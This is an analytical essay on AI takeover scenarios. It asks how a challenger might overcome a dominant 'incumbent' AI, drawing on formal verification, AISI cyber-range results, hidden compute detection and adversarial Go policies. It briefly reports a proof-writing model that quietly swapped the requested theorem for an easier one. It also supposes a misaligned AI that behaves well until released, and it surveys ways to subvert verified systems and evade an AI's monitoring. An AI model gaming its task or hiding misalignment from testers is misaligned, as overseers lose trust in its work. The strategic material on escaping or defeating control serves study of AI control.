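Machine-checked proofs have existed for nearly 60 years, but very few people can write them. In *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, Hirai (2026), a practitioner, judges that verification is cheaper than ever now that AI agents write the proofs, though this judgment is not based on measured costs.

Buterin reports from his own experience that several current models can write proofs, including one small enough to run slowly on his laptop. He can leave a model working on a proof unsupervised for hours because the checker rejects any mistake. Usually the worst outcome is no progress. But one model replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one. A checker cannot catch this, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is still valid. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work goes into making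 sure they prove the right statement.

Companies already use verified software in their products. Lean (2026) describes a program that Amazon uses to protect people's privacy in data analysis. The program has more than 12,000 lines of proof and, for one of its tasks, runs more than twice as fast as a standard unverified program. Microsoft is having its main cryptographic library verified while its engineers continue to change the code. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that two organizations challenged volunteers in April 2026 to verify the messaging app Signal.

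All of these are small compared with the software of a whole data center. But if computing power becomes the main thing needed to write proofs, an incumbent with most of the world's chips could write far more of them than anyone can today.

### Bugs in verified software

A proof is only as useful as its specification. A routine that never writes anything would also meet the copying routine's specification, because it never writes outside the buffer. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a real example from HACMS, in which researchers built an autopilot that accepted only authenticated, correctly formatted commands. This protected it against malformed messages, but the guarantee did not cover harmful messages that were correctly formatted.

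The specification can also be wrong about the machine. The seL4 project quotes a study that tested compilers on randomly generated programs. As of early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the study could not make the latest version of CompCert, a verified C compiler, produce wrong code, though every other compiler it tested had done so. But the researchers had found errors in CompCert at the edge of what its proofs covered. Buterin describes one in which CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, although the processor had room only for numbers down to −32,768. The mathematical model of the processor had left out that limit.

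The most detailed recent evidence is *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi 2026), which reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that their developers had partly verified. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover, and one of these caused decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

The findings led to a dispute with Cryspen, the company that develops one of the libraries, libcrux. Cryspen maintained in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), responded with three. Two were in the mathematical specification, and the third was in a proof that the documentation described as complete. If the specification is wrong, a correct proof shows only that the program contains the same mistake. *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic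 Software, 2026) raised the count to 16 vulnerabilities in six projects, some due to false axioms. False axioms are especially dangerous because a proof that starts from a false assumption, such as 1 = 2, can reach any conclusion.

Kobeissi is a critic of Cryspen, but Bhargavan's own account of an older library, HACL*, shows a similar pattern. HACL* has 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in code that the proofs did not cover, such as the 1,800 lines that adapt the library to different machines.

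These studies can count only errors that somebody has noticed. They suggest that an attacker should ignore the verified code and look for mistakes in its specification or in the unverified code around it.

### Where software meets the physical world

A proof about software also assumes that the hardware works as modeled. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what seL4 depends on, including a few hundred lines of low-level code, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and hardware that nobody has tampered with. Some devices, such as certain network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty device of this kind could overwrite the kernel, so engineers have to leave such devices out or verify the software that controls them.

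Configuration is another weak point. The kernel enforces whatever permissions its operators have set, so if they let the camera software write to the flight controls' memory, the helicopter is insecure even though every proof still holds. A running system of the helicopter's size has tens of thousands of objects and permissions. Cofer (2018) explains that the HACMS developers therefore generated the final system automatically from a verified design.

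Side channels leak information through something other than a program's official output, such as the time a calculation takes or the electricity it uses. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing. Buterin describes how someone a few meters from a device could recover a secret key by recording its electrical signals over hundreds of thousands of encryptions. Researchers have tried to prove resistance to such attacks, but they have to assume what an attacker can measure, and real devices have leaked information in ways those assumptions left out.

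A side channel gives an attacker only information, but that may be enough to take control. If a challenger stole a signing key this way, it could sign its own orders. A system proven to obey only properly signed orders would then obey the challenger, and the proof would still hold.

Supply chains are a problem because a proof covers a design, and an attacker can alter what is built from it. A tampered chip may pass every test and misbehave only when it receives a particular signal. The tools that produce software also need protection. Amazon's privacy program, for example, passes through a custom translator, and a flaw there could reintroduce errors that the proof had ruled out.

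Even if a computer's software is proven secure, anyone with physical access to the computer can replace its parts, interfere with its power supply or destroy it.

### The incumbent's own mind

The incumbent itself is probably a neural network, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training rather than on written instructions. Engineers could prove that a computer runs the network as designed, but this would not show that the network makes good decisions. A message that persuaded the network to shut down its defenses would not need to exploit a software bug. People have found inputs that mislead even very capable learned systems, and nobody knows how to write a useful specification that rules out all of them.

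In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a way around this problem. They want powerful AI built only in forms that provably meet human requirements. Chips would run a program only if it came with a proof that it followed the rules. Where a neural network had learned something useful, AI tools would extract its method and rewrite it as an ordinary program that a checker could verify.

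Critics accept that proofs work for small programs but doubt that proofs can cover an AI's effects on the world. A requirement such as "never harm anyone" has no exact mathematical form, and proving it would require an accurate model of everyone the AI might affect. The seL4 developers themselves stress that any claim about the physical world rests on assumptions that someone has to check by other means. Buterin adds that human intentions are too complex to write down, so no proof can show that a program matches them. Nobody has shown how to turn all of a large language model's abilities into a program that people can verify.

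These objections matter less to an incumbent than to people who want a safe AI. The incumbent would only have to prove that outsiders could not give it orders, not that its actions were good. Much of that proof would concern permissions and isolation, which seL4's proofs already cover. But the incumbent would still need information from the world to run an economy or fight a war, and a challenger could try to mislead it through that information.

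### What could an incumbent achieve in a few years?

An incumbent that had just taken power would probably be running a lot of human-written software with undiscovered flaws. It would not have to replace all of it at once. Boeing's engineers, most of whom were not verification specialists, isolated much of the helicopter's old software instead of rewriting it. An incumbent could start the same way, and it could install a new kernel across its data centers much faster than it could build new data centers. The best opportunity for a challenger that relies on ordinary software flaws may therefore last months rather than years.

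The incumbent could get much stronger guarantees by rebuilding its software from scratch. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, attribute the success of projects such as seL4 partly to developing code and proofs together instead of verifying existing programs. The incumbent could do this for all its important software, without having to stay compatible with old products or meet a release date.

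Hardware would take longer to secure. If the incumbent doubled its stock of machines every year and kept those it inherited from humans, the inherited ones would still make up almost 1 percent of the total after seven years. One tampered machine in a critical place could be enough for a challenger, so the incumbent would have good reason to retire the old ones early. The table shows how it could reduce each of the main weaknesses and what a challenger would then need.

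| Weakness | What the incumbent could do | What a challenger would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Write several independently and prove that they agree | An omission common to all of them |
| Chips and supply chains | Make its own chips and inspect samples | A surviving old machine, or access to a factory |
| Side channels | Shield its computers and keep outsiders away | A nearby sensor, or a leak that is measurable over the network |
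| Configuration | Generate it from a verified design | A mistake in the design |
| Physical access | Guard its sites and erase keys if anyone opens a machine | A way past the guards |
| The neural network | Limit what any one copy can order | An input that misleads enough copies |

Such measures could make it practically impossible for even an equally capable attacker to break into the most important software through an ordinary bug. They could not make the whole system impossible to subvert, because each measure leaves something that no proof covers. But most of the remaining openings require physical presence, earlier access or communication with the incumbent's network, and a hidden challenger with few machines might have none of these.

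*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes research at RAND that would use the same principle against a rogue AI. Defenders would rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence cannot get around, which would force the AI to use riskier methods, such as persuading people. An incumbent with verified software would put a challenger in the same position. If the incumbent no longer employed humans, the challenger would have to persuade or deceive the incumbent's copies.

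Isolation would also make a break-in less useful. Suppose a challenger had to cross three barriers to reach the controls of a weapon, with a 10 percent chance of getting through each. If the barriers were independent, its chance of reaching the controls would be one in a thousand. If all three ran the same kernel and depended on the same mistaken specification, a flaw that opened one could open the others too, and the challenger's chance would be close to 10 percent.

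Using the same software everywhere would be a serious risk for the incumbent. Buterin imagines ten versions of a program that provably behave identically and all contain the same fatal flaw. He recommends stating the same intention in many different ways and checking that the statements agree, and an incumbent could assign thousands of copies of itself to this task. But those copies may all overlook the same things, and a challenger with a different origin might notice what they missed. The challenger would have to use that discovery carefully, because attacking one machine could reveal the flaw and let the incumbent fix it on all the others.

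## Do AI attackers or AI defenders win on real networks today?

If the incumbent's software still had flaws, a challenger would have to find them before the incumbent did. AI models already search for flaws for both attackers and defenders. During 2026 they became very good at breaking into test networks that nobody was defending. There is much less evidence on how well AI can defend a network.

### Breaking into test networks

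The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with some access to the network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it must then complete a chain of 32 steps, such as stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine, to extract data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

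In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Small gains in reliability make a big difference over that many steps. If every step were equally hard, raising the success rate per step from 96 to 98 percent would raise the chance of completing the attack from about 27 to 52 percent. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed 6 of 10 attempts. However, the test range had no security staff or defensive software, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

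AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and automated software monitors the network for malicious activity. AISI also left out the planted route that earlier ranges had. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

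AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (undefended) | Claude Opus 4.6 | None, with an average of 16 of 32 steps |
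| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10, with an average of 22 steps |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened, but with nobody responding) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress, so a fairly small difference between models can change the result from constant failure to constant success. A challenger slightly too weak for its task might therefore achieve nothing.

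The test was easier than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest software updates. Most importantly, no person or AI responded to the attack.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who cautions that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he says Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He thinks it is possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

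### How fast are attackers improving?

AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time a human expert would need for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling every year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase every year.

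AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so these tasks are too short to show where the newest models would begin to fail.

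AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Organizations with access to the best models can therefore search their own systems for vulnerabilities before most attackers have equally good tools. An incumbent with a lasting lead in AI would always have this advantage over a challenger.

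### Evidence from working systems

In July 2026, AI agents also breached the working infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI has acknowledged. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These attacks are weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, because "AI-assisted" can mean anything from drafting a deceptive email to running the whole operation.

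AI attackers still fail against some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 percent in each group. Neither model solved any challenges in the highest category, "elite".

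Defenders can use the same skills. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that AISI had several models search its own cloud systems for configuration mistakes, and every model found something worth fixing. But a basic commercial alarm system did not flag the models' activity, so it might have missed an attacker too. The British government is also trying out advanced models on its own systems. *When AI leaves the lab*, its account of this work, warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited picture of real-world use.

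After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security expert Bruce Schneier is less confident in AI's ability to repair flaws than in its ability to find them, because repairs require a broader understanding of the system. Large organizations also delay updates because a bad one could stop their work.

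There are far fewer measurements of these later steps than of break-ins, so it is unclear how much AI has shortened them. Readers of Schneier's essay gave some anecdotal evidence. One pointed to Anthropic's announcement that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Another wrote that their organization already had thousands of flaws waiting for repair and could not install fixes as fast as AI found new flaws. A third noted that safety rules in some industries forbid installing a fix as soon as it is ready, and expected those rules to take years to change.

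If a software company issues 100 fixes a month and its customers take two months to install each one, about 200 flaws with known fixes are open at any time. Attackers can find many of them by comparing the old and new versions of the program. If customers installed each fix in six hours, fewer than one such flaw would be open on average. The NCSC now advises organizations to repair flaws within hours instead of days.

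### Could the flaws run out?

If nobody adds code to a program, it has a finite number of flaws, and every sound repair leaves one fewer. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its defenders repair half of the remaining ones every month. After ten months, only about one is left. The last few would probably take longer because defenders repair the easiest flaws first, but those last few would also be harder for attackers to find.

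New code brings new flaws. If programmers added 40 flaws a month to the same program, the total would fall at first and then settle into a cycle, with about 80 flaws after each batch of new code and 40 after each round of repairs. To reduce it further, the defenders would have to repair flaws faster, write better code or stop changing the program. Software companies can rarely stop changing their programs because customers want new features. AI also makes code much cheaper to write, and Schneier says that the programs it produces today are generally full of flaws.

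The initial number of flaws also matters, because in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model the defender benefits only once both sides have found most of them. If a program had 10,000 flaws and each side found 100 at random, the defender would have repaired only about one of the attacker's 100. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws typical programs contain, so it is uncertain how soon AI searches would let defenders repair most of the flaws that attackers find.

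### Which side gains at which stage?

Schneier expects the balance to depend on the kind of software and how well its owners maintain it.

| Stage or target | Side that gains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New code | Defender | AI can find and repair most flaws before release |
| Old software and devices | Attacker | Many have no security team, and some cannot accept updates |
| The delay before a fix is in place | Attacker, unless AI can shorten it | The flaw stays open |
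| Subtle flaws left after the easy ones | Depends on cooperation | Defenders can share the cost of searching, but attackers can use one flaw against many targets |
| People and defensive AIs | Uncertain | Deception and stolen passwords work without a software flaw |

In this account, old software gives attackers their best opportunity. Household devices and industrial equipment, including the controls of power grids and refineries, are especially weak. Schneier is more hopeful about programs that AI writes for a single user, because attackers usually can't get a copy to study and a flaw in one program may not exist in any other.

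As ordinary software flaws become rare, Schneier expects attackers either to use the remaining ones sparingly, to avoid detection, or to exploit them quickly and widely before anyone repairs them. He also expects attackers to deceive people and to manipulate the defensive AIs themselves, for example by hiding an instruction in a file that a defensive AI has to read. He considers it unclear whether anyone will ever solve this problem. He calls his forecast optimistic, and it assumes that AI keeps getting better at writing and repairing code.

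### Sending one AI to hunt another

A specialized AI could also attack a hostile AI directly on the computers the hostile AI occupies. Vermeer examined this and two other emergency measures, electromagnetic pulses and an internet shutdown, for RAND in November 2025. Specialized AI seemed relatively more likely to work than the other two, though he called it highly speculative.

"Digital vermin", a concept from Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving the rogue AI less to run on. They would need to hack into new systems, stay there, and rewrite themselves as conditions changed. Ideally, they would also have an off switch for use after the crisis. Vermeer doubts that they could adapt fast enough to survive against a sufficiently capable rogue AI, which might also find and use the off switch.

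The plan also assumes that the rogue AI has not already protected its machines against such programs. Even partial protection could be enough to stop them from spreading. If each copy tries to enter three machines before the rogue AI deletes it, and half the attempts succeed, each copy leaves an average of 1.5 successors, and a single copy becomes more than 3,000 after 20 rounds. If repairs cut the success rate to 30 percent, each copy leaves an average of 0.9 successors, and 1,000 copies shrink to about 120 after 20 rounds.

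A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI on infected systems and remove it. It would need hacking skills similar to the rogue AI's and the ability to defeat an adaptive opponent with a lot of computing power. It would also have to stay under human control or be aligned with human aims. Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict, because restrictions that kept the AI safe might also deny it the independence it needs to win. This dilemma applies mainly to a tool that humans have to restrain. An aligned challenger could act independently without becoming a second threat, but only if its builders had solved the alignment problem.

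Vermeer identifies computing power as one advantage that might make up for such restrictions. The rogue AI in his scenario has to steal it from scattered devices, while the hunter could have whole data centers to itself. An entrenched AI would have that advantage instead, because it would own the data centers and the hunter would have to steal computing power.

### From human networks to an incumbent's

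Today's attackers succeed largely because of conditions an incumbent could change. Their targets run old software and rely on people to configure and update them, and in AISI's tests nobody fought back. An incumbent that owned all its machines could install a fix everywhere within hours. It could scrap devices that can't be updated, stop adding features to important programs, and have copies of itself watch every network. It could also replace its most critical software with programs it had proved correct.

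The 2026 results therefore suggest that a challenger with skills like GPT-6.2 Astra's could break into many of the networks an incumbent had just inherited from humans. They don't show how likely it would be to succeed once the incumbent had rebuilt those networks.

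## Could a challenger be built without the incumbent noticing?

Building a challenger takes chips, electricity and months or years of work, and an incumbent that noticed could stop the project early. Nobody has studied whether people could hide such a project from a superintelligence. The nearest evidence comes from research on whether inspectors could find a state's secret data centers under an international agreement to limit AI.

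The inspectors' successes are better evidence about an incumbent than their failures, because an incumbent with their access would almost certainly find any project they could find and might also find many they would miss.

### How many chips are unaccounted for?

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of such an agreement into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of known chips, tracking new chips from the factory onward, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as AI comes to need less computing power, because small facilities are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

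New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced chips, using machines that only ASML makes, and three companies supply the memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for leading AI chips are infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. A hidden project would therefore have to use chips that already exist.

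Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China, which left 3.36 million with smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The real maximum is probably much lower, because one owner would need to have every missing chip, and running them all in one place would take at least a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

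Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The buildings Epoch AI has mapped house only 15 percent of the chips. Most of the other 85 percent are not hidden. They are unmapped because the project looked only for the largest facilities.

Smuggling has already caused a government to lose track of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median. The estimate does not show that anyone gathered these chips in one place, or that the Chinese government could not find them.

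### How small is too small to see?

An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts. The rest of the servers and the network switches raise the total to about 150 megawatts (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). Nearly all of this power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings.

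Koopmanschap and Barten use a simpler figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The table gives their findings for undisguised facilities.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Can outside observers recognize it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | Mostly, by satellite |
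| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Similar to a hospital's or a supermarket's | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Hardly ever |

The threshold of 10,000 comes from one test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four cases are too few to set the threshold exactly, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

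Electricity records have a similar limit. An earlier study estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could perhaps visit every site that uses over 10 megawatts. But millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts, so a small data center's consumption does not stand out.

Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They did not investigate concealment closely, so the range is very uncertain.

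Teague and colleagues examined a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Satellites would probably not detect its heat, and underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to pick up its sound. Its construction would be much easier to notice, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and observers can track them.

Repairs would be another problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and many repairs require someone to handle the equipment. Teague and colleagues therefore consider the seabed an unlikely choice compared with sites on land. Construction and repairs create visible activity at other sites too, so a challenger that had to expand after the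 takeover would be more likely to be noticed than one completed beforehand.

Research leaves much less physical evidence than a data center. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to work out about half of them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, and testing them at scale takes far more computing power. A small group could probably keep its ideas secret, but it would have much more trouble hiding the machines needed to show that they work at scale.

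### Why a hidden project is slow

A project small enough to escape notice also has less computing power for research. *AI 2040*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, quantifies this trade-off. In the scenario, which the group recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China agree to "Plan A", which moves their AI chips into data centers that both can inspect. One branch assumes that a secret project keeps about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research. The secret project therefore has about 0.5 percent of the computing power that everyone else uses for research.

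The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group estimates inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group also estimates that a state that hid the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage.

The delay depends on how closely research speed follows computing power, which, as Scher notes, nobody has publicly established. If the two were proportional, a project with 0.5 percent of the computing power would need 200 years to match one year of progress elsewhere. If speed rose with the square root of computing power, the project would need 14 years, and with an exponent of 0.3, about five.

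Better algorithms shorten the delay because they reduce the computing power a project needs. Suppose that training a strong enough challenger would occupy the hidden chips for 32 years with present methods. If outside research leaked to the project and halved the work every year, the project could wait four and a half years for better methods and then train the model in about a year and a half, finishing in six years. If the work halved only every four years, the project would need almost 16 years. Plan A therefore calls for most progress to come from additional chips, because knowledge of algorithms, unlike chips, spreads to secret projects.

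In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, one critic argued that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centers would then do little. If a human brain's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, as Forethought estimated, 100 H100s at 10^15 operations a second each could perform that many in four months, in a facility practically invisible from outside. A defender of the plan replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Sudden breakthroughs that work on little hardware also seem to have been rare. But the brain shows that such efficiency is physically possible, so the disagreement is about how soon anyone will achieve it.

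A challenger would get less help from leaks than the secret project in the scenario, because an incumbent would have no reason to publish its research. The incumbent would also keep building chips. If its computing power doubled every year while the challenger's stayed the same, a 200-to-1 advantage would grow to 6,400 to 1 in five years. A hidden project might still catch up in software once technology reached its limits, but it would have to stay hidden until then.

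A preserved model would avoid much of the delay, but its keepers would face the same trade-off as soon as they tried to improve it.

### The incumbent as inspector

Treaty inspectors need permission for much of what they do. Satellites can photograph any country, but aircraft need permission to enter its airspace, and inspectors can get electricity records only if its power companies cooperate. An incumbent could use all of these methods at once in the territory it controlled. It could also record the location and activity of every chip it owned.

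The incumbent could also act on much weaker evidence. Suppose one of 20,000 data centers hides a challenger, and a test detects a hidden project 90 percent of the time but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other sites. It would flag about 200 innocent data centers, so any given flagged site would have less than a half percent chance of hiding the challenger. No inspector could accuse a government on that basis, but an incumbent could cut the power to every flagged site and have a 90 percent chance of stopping the project.

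False alarms would be a bigger problem for the incumbent if the challenger were small enough to resemble an ordinary business. Among three million businesses, the same test would wrongly flag 30,000. An incumbent that still depended on human workers and suppliers might not want to shut down so many, but it would lose little by doing so once robots had replaced those workers and suppliers. If it had killed or displaced most people, ordinary buildings would be dark, and a building with power and cooling would stand out even if it used only 0.1 megawatts.

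The incumbent could also watch people. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance leading AI. An incumbent that could spare a million copies of itself could assign dozens to each of them. Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find a secret project. Whistleblowers would have less reason to help a misaligned incumbent than a treaty organization, but the incumbent could bribe or threaten them. Scher's list also includes sting operations, which the incumbent could run by setting up fake projects to attract recruits.

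As AI systems take over research, the incumbent would have to monitor them as well as human researchers. Scher points out that AIs are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. On the other hand, monitoring AIs raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, though such objections would not restrain a misaligned incumbent.

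How much all this helps the incumbent depends on how entrenched it is. A system at large controls little territory and cannot inspect other people's buildings, so it would have to learn about rival projects mainly through the networks it had broken into. Its opponents could build a challenger openly in a well-defended data center, and secrecy would help only by reducing the risk of sabotage.

Secrecy could determine whether anyone finishes building a challenger to a dominant AI system. Even in states it did not control, the system could find large data centers by satellite and break into computers, but it could not read electricity meters or search every building. Acting on suspicion would also be riskier there, because attacking 200 data centers in a nuclear-armed state could start a war that the incumbent might not be ready for.

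A singleton would control all territory and could search it as often as it liked. If each yearly search had only a 30 percent chance of finding a small facility, the facility would have less than a 3 percent chance of surviving ten searches. A stored model that nobody was running would use no electricity and give off no heat, so research on detecting data centers is little help in estimating how long it could stay hidden. But the model could do nothing until someone ran it. The other possible challenger is a group within the incumbent that already has access to its computers.

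### Who would check that the challenger was aligned?

Builders who escaped detection would still need to know whether their AI shared human aims. Plan A's supporters think this would take a lot of work even under good conditions. In the scenario, development pauses when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and a huge number of these AIs then spend about ten years working on alignment. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report suspicious behavior to people. Researchers also create misaligned AIs under strict controls to see how they behave. Alexander would give the AIs until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure.

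A hidden project would have a small staff and few chips, and chips used for safety tests could not also help the challenger catch up. It would also have trouble getting independent advice, because each adviser would be another person who could expose it. Suppose each person who knew about the project had a 2 percent chance per year of exposing it, by accident or on purpose. A team of 20 would have a 67 percent chance of keeping the secret for a year, but a team of 100 would have a 13 percent chance. The builders could use AIs as reviewers, but if those came from the model they were supposed to check, they might share its flaws.

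Plan A also lets people keep AIs in guarded data centers and use their work without fully trusting them, as long as the AIs are no more capable than top human experts. A challenger's builders would eventually have to give up this safeguard, because a challenger can't fight an incumbent while confined to a data center. They would have to release it when it was powerful enough to win, and they could then no longer correct a mistake.

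Tests provide only limited reassurance. If an AI passed all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, its builders could be about 95 percent confident that it would fail less than once in 1,000 similar situations. But a hidden laboratory could not safely run a test similar to releasing the AI to fight a superintelligence. A misaligned AI that recognized the tests could also behave well until its release.

Spending longer checking whether the challenger is aligned would also give the incumbent longer to find the project. Suppose the incumbent has a 3 percent chance of discovering the project each month, and the chance that the challenger is aligned is 30 percent after one year of work and 60 percent after three. The chance that the challenger is both aligned and undiscovered would then be about 21 percent after one year and 20 percent after three.

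| Time before release | Incumbent finds the project | Builders release an aligned AI | Builders release a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 31% | 21% | 49% |
| 3 years | 67% | 20% | 13% |

With these invented numbers, two more years of checking would make the builders much less likely to release a second misaligned AI, but would not make an aligned challenger more likely. Whether that is worth the wait depends on how people are living under the incumbent. If the incumbent had left them some territory, a second misaligned AI could take it away. If the incumbent was about to kill everyone who remained, they would have little to lose by releasing the challenger early.

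A model that developers had tested openly before the takeover would be a better starting point. Its keepers would know how it had behaved in ordinary use, and outside experts might have examined it. But it might still share a flaw with the incumbent. Any major improvement made in hiding would also produce a different system that the keepers would have to check again.

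## What do weaker players' wins over stronger ones show?

A challenger that came out of hiding would probably still be weaker than the incumbent. Weaker players sometimes beat much stronger ones, and there is good data on some of these upsets. In Go, a program that loses to amateurs learned to beat one that plays far better than any human. Handicap matches in chess show how many missing pieces a given amount of skill can make up for, and records of past wars show how often the weaker state won.

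### A bad Go player that beat a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and then searches through possible continuations. This search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With more than about 128 visits, KataGo plays better than any human.

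In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo. This attacker played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo. It could also run KataGo's network on any position to help predict KataGo's moves, but it could not see the numbers inside the network. Because the attacker began by playing at random, it practiced on early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

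The first attack got KataGo to end the game too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the same attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

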